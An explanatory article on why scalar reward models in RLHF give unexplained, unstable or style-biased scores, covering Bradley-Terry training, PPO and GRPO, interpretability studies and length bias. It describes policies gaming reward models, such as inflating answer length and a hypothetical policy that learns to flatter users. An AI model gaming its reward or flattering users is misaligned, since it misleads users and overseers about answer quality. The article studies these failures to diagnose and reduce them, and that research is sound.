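# Why scalar reward models fail in RLHF: unexplained scores, unstable verdicts and what the policy cannot learn from them

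## How a reward model is trained and how its score trains a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for tasks that have no answer key, such as drafting a difficult letter, where people can often tell which of two answers is better but couldn't write down a rule for deciding. Asking a person about every answer during training would take far too long, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to judge answers instead. The classic kind, a scalar reward model, takes a prompt and a response and outputs only a single number, the score. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that get higher scores.

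The method took its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Labellers then compared the resulting model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their choices. Finally, OpenAI trained the policy on 31,000 new prompts without human labels, using the reward model's score as the only measure of success.

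### From preference pairs to one number

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one the labeller preferred. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which is quicker than judging pairs one by one because a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. OpenAI therefore kept each prompt's pairs together as one training item. The labels themselves were noisy, as the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

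Some developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response to another. For early versions of Claude, Anthropic's annotators used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) also describes work in which language models supply some or all of the preferences, mainly because human labels are so expensive.

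A reward model usually starts as a language model. A language model's output layer converts its internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers, into a score for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers replace that layer with a reward head, a linear layer with a single output. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers take the score at the last token, where the network has processed the whole response. The reward head multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Whatever the network has computed about the response's accuracy, tone or length can affect the score only through that sum.

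### The Bradley-Terry loss

Labels are choices and the reward head outputs numbers, so the developers need an assumption that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

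The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives one half. Training adjusts the network to make the labels it has as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, a margin of 0.8. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the chosen response is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller had picked the other response, the same scores would have given that label a probability of only 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is one minus the probability of the observed label, so it is 0.69 for the mistaken prediction and 0.31 for the correct one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory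 of deep learning, calls this procedure logistic regression on reward differences.

Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4. The margin is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same holds if a different constant is added for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply identical preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 6.2 on one prompt and 1.2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. The training data only supports comparing scores within the same prompt. OpenAI used this freedom to shift its reward model's scores so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

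Multiplying the scores does change the loss. If both double, the margin becomes 1.6, the predicted preference rises to 0.83 and the loss falls to 0.18. The data therefore constrain the size of margins, but only indirectly. If 69 out of 100 labellers preferred the first of two responses, the best-fitting margin would be 0.8. When a pair has only one label, the size of its margin depends on the labels on similar pairs and on the assumption that the sigmoid is the right curve. When all the labels favour the same response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the margin's final size depends partly on how long training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a messier process, and judging a reward model by its behaviour in use, its calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) and its accuracy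 (the share of held-out preference pairs that it ranks as the labels do).

### Training the policy against the score

The developers now freeze the reward model and let the policy generate. For each prompt x the policy writes a response y, the reward model outputs r(x, y), and training changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left at that, the policy could wander into kinds of text that the reward model never met in its own training. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

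maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate. *Direct Preference Optimization* adds that it also preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

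The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies every factor by the same amount and the rescaling cancels it. The size of the differences between scores does affect the policy. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 0.8, the optimal policy at β = 1 favours the higher-scoring one by 2.2 to 1, the same 0.69 to 0.31 split that the Bradley-Terry model predicted for the labellers. At β = 0.1 the odds rise to nearly 3,000 to 1. Halving the margin to 0.4 at that β reduces them to about 55 to 1.

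The labels could have been identical in those last two cases, because "chosen" and "rejected" record only which response was preferred. The policy's behaviour therefore depends on a quantity that no labeller reported, and it depends on it steeply when β is small.

Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a real language model because rescaling would require a sum over every possible response. *Direct Preference Optimization* rearranges the formula so that the policy can learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Developers who keep the reward model approach the optimum by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and slightly adjusting their probabilities.

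### Advantage, PPO and GRPO

A raw score is a poor guide to whether training should make a response more or less likely. A score of 1.2 is good if the policy usually gets 0.5 on that prompt, but bad if it usually gets 2. Reinforcement learning methods therefore use the advantage, which is how far a response scored above or below what was expected. Training makes the response's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

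Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, the value network, to predict the expected reward from the prompt and the text so far. OpenAI initialised this network from the reward model. PPO compares the actual reward with the prediction to get an advantage for each token, then takes several small steps on the same batch of responses. At each step it computes the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. With a band of 20%, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still doesn't improve the training objective. OpenAI subtracted the KL penalty from the reward in small amounts, one at every token.

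Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, removes the value network. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO uses the group's average score as the expected score. If four responses score 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the average is 0.8, and their differences from it are +0.4, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. GRPO divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores to get the response's advantage, which it assigns to every token in that response. It uses PPO's clipping, but the KL penalty is usually a separate term in the objective, as in the version given in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

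### Other kinds of reward, and scalar models in 2026

Neither algorithm needs a scalar reward model. For some tasks, a program can check the response and supply the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simplest form of this verifiable reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run tests. Such a checker has no learned parameters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, but it can check only what someone can state as an unambiguous rule.

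For everything else, the main alternative to a scalar model is a generative reward model, a language model that gives its verdict as text, with or without written reasons first. The one NVIDIA trained for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads a conversation and two candidate responses, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both, and then produces a helpfulness score for each and a ranking. Generating all that text takes computing time. *CAMEL* (2026) describes scalar models as efficient and stable by comparison, but hard to interpret.

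NVIDIA chose its generative reward model over Bradley-Terry models, hoping the policy would game the reward less, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also reports using a generative model for tasks that no program can check. Scalar models remained in use, however. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open-weight model, describes a mixture of rules, generative reward models and "outcome reward models", which give a finished response a single learned score. The developers kept the outcome models for their low variance and training efficiency, but conceded that a policy can exploit them more easily. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) reports a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to 18,891 preferences from 1,819 people. The model averages the scores of five small networks, and GRPO uses that average directly as the reward, with eight responses per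 prompt.

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent example. It put a model through supervised fine-tuning and then seven stages of reinforcement learning, starting with mathematics and coding, which had verifiable rewards, and ending with RLHF. The RLHF stage used GRPO on scores from an open scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with a penalty for length. The team put this stage last because it thought the policy was most likely to game the preference reward, and a late stage leaves less time for that. RLHF raised the model's win rate on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. These are sizeable gains from a scalar score so late in training, though some of the improvement may reflect a style that automated judges like, since a language model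 does the judging on Arena-Hard.

### Three complaints that often travel together

Critics of scalar reward models tend to make several charges together. Jia and colleagues write that such models squeeze many-sided preferences into one opaque score, and that this "information bottleneck" often leads to brittleness and reward hacking (raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure). Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) write in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that scalar models are prone to reward hacking because they write no chain of reasoning. These causal links may be real, but they need evidence, because one flaw does not logically imply another.

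One complaint is that reward model scores come with no explanation. A developer who sees a score of 1.2 cannot tell whether correct facts or tidy headings produced it. That makes the score hard to audit, but it could still rank every pair of responses correctly.

Another problem is that the score can be wrong or unstable. For example, a reward model may score a longer answer higher than a shorter one with the same content, or reverse its ranking of two similar answers after a trivial rewording. The test is whether its scores agree with careful human judgement. Written reasons are not enough to show this, because a language model can give a fluent justification for a bad verdict.

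The remaining complaint is that the score gives the policy too little information, since one number for a thousand-word response does not identify which sentences helped or hurt. But a verifiable reward carries just as little information, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as proof that training on simple rule-based rewards can work remarkably well. A generative reward model does not automatically give the policy more information either. The standard forms of PPO and GRPO need its verdict as a number, so its written reasons never reach the policy.

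## Why the score comes without reasons

Reasons are missing from both the labels used to train a scalar reward model and the score it outputs. The labels record which response a person preferred but not why. The network then reduces everything it has computed about a response to one number, which does not show how the network reached it. Fixing one problem would not fix the other. Even if annotators justified every choice in writing, a network trained only on the choices would still output only a number. A fully transparent network would reveal just what it had learned from the labels, which might not match the annotators' reasons.

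### From 4,096 numbers to one

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model with eight billion parameters, represents a finished response internally as a list of 4,096 numbers. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes the reward head's weighted sum as

r = w · h + b

where h is that list, w is a list of 4,096 learned weights and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Moving h at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, and 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions lie at right angles to w. Two responses can therefore differ in nearly every respect that the network represents and still get the same score.

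Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop, and the correct answer is 30 days. One answer is just "30 days". The other thanks the customer, sympathises about the laptop and says they have 60 days. For simplicity, let h contain only two numbers, correctness and courtesy, with weights of 1 and 1.5. The curt answer has a correctness of 3 and a courtesy of −1, so it scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The polite answer has a correctness of −1.5 and a courtesy of 2, so it scores −1.5 + 3 = 1.5.

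A developer who sees two answers both score 1.5 cannot tell that one needs a fact corrected and the other needs a friendlier tone, or that the reward model gives courtesy more weight than correctness. In a real network, the developer can't simply read these reasons from h either, because none of its 4,096 numbers is labelled "correctness".

The score can be traced further back through the network. Each layer adds a contribution to h, so the score splits exactly into one term per component plus a few constants. Nadaf computed these terms for the Skywork model, then tested whether they identified the components that mattered. He swapped each component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response and measured how much the score changed. On one helpfulness pair, the largest term, 5.60 points, came from a block in the last layer, yet swapping the blocks in the last layers had almost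 no effect. Swapping a block in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf attributes this to the fact that other late components can compensate for a missing one, whereas everything later depends on the early layers. He tested only one pair in each of three categories, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain, but even one such pair shows that an exact breakdown of the score can fail to locate its causes.

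### Why more pairs need not reveal the reason

A labeller who prefers "30 days" to the polite answer may have checked the returns policy or may simply like short answers, but the label is the same. Reducing ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" can also discard clues that annotators recorded about their reasons. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, is converted into plain preference pairs for training.

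Collecting more labels may not help, because different reward functions can fit the same labels equally well. Suppose every preferred response in a dataset is correct and cites a source, and every rejected response is wrong and cites nothing. One reward function gives 2 points for correctness and none for a citation, another gives 1 point for each, and a third gives 2 points for a citation and none for correctness. All three score the preferred response 2 points higher in every pair, so they have the same loss however many such pairs are added. They disagree when a correct response without a source is compared with a wrong response that cites one. The first predicts that 88% of people will prefer the correct response, the second predicts an even split, and the third predicts 12%.

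Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this ambiguity formally for several kinds of data, including comparisons, and note that it often remains even with infinite data. But the ambiguity can be harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a developer who only wants the best policy doesn't need the true reward function, since any function with the same best policy will do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that ideal comparison data would determine that policy. If people chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the developer knew their choice probabilities for every possible pair, the total reward of each response would be fixed up to a constant.

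The citation dataset falls short of that ideal because it has no pairs that separate correctness from citations. A few hundred such pairs would do more to distinguish the three functions than another million like the existing ones. But even ideal data can't distinguish two people's reasons if they always make the same choices. One may like citations because they can check them, and the other because citations suggest effort.

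### Working backwards from the scores

Several groups have tried to recover the reasons from trained reward models. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to mark the responses in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (160,800 pairs) for the presence of 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and refusal. They then fitted a regression that predicted a reward model's scores from these marks, with a separate baseline for each prompt. A feature's coefficient, which they call its "feature imprint", estimates how many points the feature is worth when the other features stay the same.

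The study compared two versions of a small reward model with 435 million parameters, one from before training on this dataset and one from after. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where the later model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training had apparently taught the model roughly what the dataset was meant to teach. Even so, the later model ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label. Some of these disagreements may come from poor labels rather than poor scores. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both versions ranked against it, compared with 86% of the pairs that both ranked in line with it.

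A regression like this can cover only the features that someone listed. Its coefficients also describe associations in existing text, where eloquent answers may tend to be helpful ones, so they don't show what would happen if someone made a response more eloquent. Revel and colleagues add that some of the marks changed when a different language model did the labelling.

Editing the responses tests a proposed reason more directly. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads two responses and proposes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. Another step rewrites the lower-scoring response to add the behaviour and the higher-scoring response to remove it, changing as little else as possible. A proposed reason passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. When GPT-4o proposed the reasons, 35% to 38% passed, depending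 on the reward model. Training smaller models on the outcomes of these tests raised the pass rate to between 38% and 48%. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures. But more than half of the reasons failed even though they were plausible enough for a capable language model to suggest, which is a good argument against trusting untested explanations of a score.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied reward scores without proposing reasons for them. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. One gave high scores to words such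 as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest scores went mainly to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" above "love" and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

Both models also scored some ordinary names for minority groups near the bottom. To compare the scores with human opinion, Christian and colleagues used rankings of more than 7,000 items, covering people, things and concepts, from a website where visitors choose between two items at a time. "Black people" ranked about 200th in the visitors' choices and about 6,600th on average across the ten reward models. A gap that large is hard to dismiss, even though the visitors were not a representative sample and one-word answers are very different from what reward models normally judge.

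Christian and colleagues suspect that the names of these groups appear unusually often in rejected, unsafe responses. A reward model trained on such data could learn to penalise either hateful statements or the name of the group, since both rules would fit many of the same pairs. The researchers couldn't confirm this because the developers had documented their training data poorly. The researchers' method is good at finding suspicious scores, but the developer still has to work out where those scores came from.

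### Building the reasons into the model

Another approach is to build the score from meaningful parts. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024, was an early and influential example. They trained it on ratings for 19 criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, to predict a separate score for each from the internal state h. A small additional network weights each criterion based on the prompt, so safety can dominate for a dangerous request but matter little for an algebra question. The final reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

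ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs for testing reward models, against 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Some of that gain may come from the extra ratings, but the result suggests that separate criteria need not reduce accuracy. Most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so a score labelled "helpfulness" had partly measured how much the response contained. Wang and colleagues had to subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, object more generally that each criterion's score is as unexplained as the single score it replaced. Rating every response on many criteria is also expensive.

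Zhang and colleagues instead take the components of the score from the network itself. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an internal state as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response, and the reward is a weighted sum of the active ones. GPT-4o then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. It described one positively weighted feature as "Calculations and programming". Because that description only names a subject, a developer would learn that mathematical content had raised the score, but not whether the reward model had detected that the mathematics was right.

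Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also let the model find its own criteria, which they call factors. They write the score as

r = θ · Φ

where θ lists how strongly a response activates each factor and Φ lists how much each factor is worth across all responses. Neither list can contain negative numbers, and training pushes many of the entries towards zero. The score is therefore a sum of relatively few positive contributions, and a strength can't cancel a fault as it did in the laptop example. A faulty response simply earns less. The method is Bayesian because the model learns a probability distribution for each entry instead of a single value, which lets it represent uncertainty about noisy labels.

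This structure improved accuracy, particularly when data was scarce. With 40,000 training pairs and a two-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.5% to 72.5%. For an eight-billion-parameter model that was already strong, it rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%. In a test where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

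The evidence that the factors are real reasons is weaker. Duan and colleagues argue that the factors are mathematically unique, apart from their order and scale, if they are sparse and some distinct pattern activates one factor alone. In their main analysis, they used GPT-5 to interpret the factors. They also retrained the model with different random seeds, a different base model and a different dataset, and report that seven families of meaning recur in every setting. Their list of factors doesn't quite support that claim. One of the two repeat runs has no factor for concise mathematical style, and neither does the run with a different base model. In the other repeat run, factor 823 appears under both refusing unsafe requests and complying with them. Perhaps it responds to dangerous topics in general, but then it would explain little about why a particular response scored well.

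### Using the internal state in training

All of this work treats the internal state as something for people to interpret. In *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, Li, Fu and Guo (2026) use it to train the policy without interpreting it. They begin by observing that a reward model can score opposite responses nearly equally even though its internal states for them clearly differ.

Their method changes GRPO between the scoring and the calculation of advantages. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and the reward model supplies both a score and an internal state for each. The method measures the distance between every two internal states and converts it to a similarity between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the scores so that similar responses receive similar scores, while keeping each score close to its original value. The solution is

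r̃ = (I + λL)⁻¹ r

where r is the list of original scores, r̃ the adjusted list, I the identity matrix, L a matrix built from the similarities, and λ the strength of the adjustment. If two responses have almost identical internal states and score 1 and 2, then with λ = 1 the adjusted scores are about 1.33 and 1.67. If the internal states are very far apart, the scores stay at 1 and 2. GRPO then computes its advantages from the adjusted scores in the usual way.

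With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the adjustment raised the win rate on an earlier version of Arena-Hard from 51.5% to 57.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar benchmark, the win rate corrected for length rose from 36.3% to 42.9%. Ratings on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, barely changed, from 7.84 to 7.85 out of 10. Language models judged the responses in all three.

In one control, Li and colleagues repeated the training with similarities computed from the scores alone, and the policy did about as well as with ordinary GRPO. Similarities from the policy's own internal states helped somewhat. When the researchers shuffled the reward model's internal states, so that each response had the wrong one, performance dropped below ordinary GRPO. Pulling every score towards the group average achieved at best 52.3% on Arena-Hard, so the gain did not come from smoothing itself. The reward model's internal state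 contains information about preferences that the final projection discards, and training can use it.

It is less clear how much this implies about missing reasons, because the method uses the internal state only to decide which responses resemble each other. Its main effect is to average out noise. The average reward rose most in groups whose scores were widely spread, and fell slightly in groups whose scores were close together. The distance between two internal states also correlated with the difference in scores at 0.71 to 0.87, depending on the reward model, so much of what the internal state encodes about these responses was already in the score. If the two laptop answers were the only responses in a group, both would keep their 1.5. Other responses could make their scores differ, for instance if the curt answer resembled several correct answers with higher scores, but the method would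 still not identify the error about the 60 days.

### Who needs the reasons

An unexplained score most directly harms the developers who debug the reward model and the auditors who check it. Suppose a policy has started to flatter its users, and the flattering responses all score well. The reward model may be rewarding agreement, warmth, or some other quality those responses share. Each cause requires different new preference pairs, and a developer who guesses wrong pays for data that doesn't fix the fault. A developer who knows the cause has more options, such as removing the direction in h that tracks length or hedging.

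Nadaf notes that tools like his need the model's weights, so outside auditors cannot use them on the leading laboratories' proprietary reward models. The editing test that He and colleagues use needs only a way to score new text, so a company could allow it without releasing the weights. A generative reward model gives reasons in plain language, but these may not be the reasons that produced its verdict.

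None of this evidence settles whether unexplained scores also make the policy worse, since standard PPO and GRPO use a score of 1.5 in the same way whether or not anyone can explain it.

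## How length and style get into the score

Some errors in reward models' scores are systematic, and the best documented is a preference for longer responses. Length is one of many surface features, which can change while the substance of a response stays the same. Others include formatting and a confident tone.

### From a slight imbalance to a strong preference

Preference datasets slightly favour the longer of two responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer response was preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people judged answers to general questions, and 59.6% of the time among Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes. The figure was 63.1% in RLCD, a dataset of dialogues in which a language model was told to write both good and bad replies.

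Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives weight to any feature that predicts the label, whatever the reason. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time, and a reward model can detect only which response is longer. Scoring both responses equally gives an average loss of 0.693. Scoring the longer one 0.41 higher predicts a 60% chance that it wins, and the average loss falls to 0.673. Training therefore teaches the model to add points for length even if it has learned nothing about content.

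Length is also much easier to detect than a factual error or a gap in an argument. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair's margin over several rounds of training. Most margins stayed near zero, so the model had learned little about those pairs. Where the margins were large, the model usually scored the longer response higher, including in most of its confident mistakes.

The trained models depended on length far more than the labels did. Among eight responses to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and one model's scores averaged 0.72. Yet the same model ranked only 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, about six points better than a rule that always picks the longer response.

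Formatting and other habits of style can enter in the same way, especially when language models write the responses. Some developers build preference pairs by having a large model write every preferred response and a small model write every rejected one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single stylistic feature then predicts the label:

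accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

Here p_c is the share of the large model's responses that have the feature, and p_r is the share for the small model. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the small one in 40%, a judge that always picks the response with bullet points, and flips a coin when both or neither have them, will be right 70% of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't shrink the gap, because it comes from how the two models write. Curci and colleagues studied direct preference optimization, but the formula depends only on how the developers made the pairs, so it also applies to reward model data. Drawing responses from many models shrinks the gap, unless the better models all use the feature more often.

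### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

A reward model should score a longer answer higher when the extra length adds useful detail. If a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop, "30 days from delivery, with the receipt" is more useful than "30 days". A paragraph that states the 30-day limit three times is longer still but no more useful, so the repetition shouldn't raise its score. A correlation between length and score doesn't separate useful detail from padding, so it can't show on its own that a reward model is biased.

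For the same reason, removing the length imbalance from the data can also remove useful information. Singhal and colleagues discarded training pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost at every difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Some of the drop in accuracy may be due to having fewer pairs. On RLCD, the same balancing only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

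The researchers got better results by adding pairs in which a rejected answer to the right prompt was labeled better than a preferred answer to a different prompt. This halved the correlation with length on WebGPT to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%. The extra pairs train the reward model to favor responses that address the prompt. They may also have counteracted length directly, since the off-topic answer had been preferred for its own prompt and was therefore more likely to be the longer one.

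### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues then used PPO to train a Llama policy with seven billion parameters against each reward model. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens and the average reward rose by 0.82. To measure the effect of length, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each band. The average gain within bands was only 0.02, so most of the increase came from the policy learning to write longer answers, which had scored higher even before training.

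On this measure, features other than length accounted for 2% of the reward gained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is rough, because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. A heavier KL penalty, which kept the policy closer to its starting point, raised the WebGPT share to only 15%.

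The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a formula that depends only on length and gives the highest reward when a response has a target number of tokens. On WebGPT, language model judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the learned reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have been biased toward longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, although those answers were longer than the ones trained on the formula. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more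 descriptively. Even so, the learned reward model did only about as well as a formula that counts tokens, so the policy learned very little about quality from it.

### Testing style and correctness separately

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that varies style independently of correctness. Earlier benchmarks often paired a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. GPT-4o wrote both responses for most of RM-Bench. The researchers induced it to insert factual errors into answers to general questions. For mathematics and code, they sampled solutions until they had a correct one and a wrong one.

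GPT-4o then wrote three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three splits.

| Correct response | Wrong response: short | Wrong response: detailed | Wrong response: detailed, with Markdown |
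|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the easy split, the correct response also has the richer style, so a preference for style raises accuracy. In the normal split, the styles match. In the hard split, the wrong response has the richer style. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on all three.

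In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The error had lowered the score by only 0.01, so a few extra words were enough to rank the wrong sentence above the correct one.

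Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy of 89.0% on the easy split, 74.7% on the normal split and 46.6% on the hard split. Random guessing would give 50%. On hard comparisons in mathematics, its accuracy was 28.4%.

Scores have since risen sharply. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 86.5% on the hard split for a new model built on the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and 93.5% for a version trained on more data. Both are still scalar reward models, so reducing a response to one number does not make a bias towards style inevitable. But other models in the series scored much lower, with 70.1% for one built on Qwen3-8B and 54.8% for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists the Llama model's average over the three splits as 92.8%, slightly above the 91.5% of its best proposed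 system, which uses a much larger language model as the judge.

A reward model can also be biased against richer style or greater length. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the models in the original comparison, had an accuracy of 69.4% on the hard split but only 57.5% on the easy one, so richer style counted against the correct response. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found that when reward models combine scores for several criteria, their penalties for verbosity could outweigh the credit for a correct answer if that answer was longer.

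### Newer models that penalise length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined this overcorrection in five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one came from the research institute AllenAI, and one was an older, smaller model released in 2023 and based on DeBERTa.

Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 100 times. From these attempts they took a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and a wrong one, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words without changing its result. Each reward model compared the wrong answer with both correct versions. The researchers allowed scores to depend on length, provided that extra words did not make a reward model score a wrong answer above a correct one.

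| Reward model | Ranks short correct answer above wrong one | Ranks long correct answer above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it scored the correct answer higher 83.7% of the time when that answer was longer. The newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was verbose, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell by 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Some of the drop may reflect clumsy rewriting, but a clumsily written correct solution to a mathematics problem should still score higher than a wrong one.

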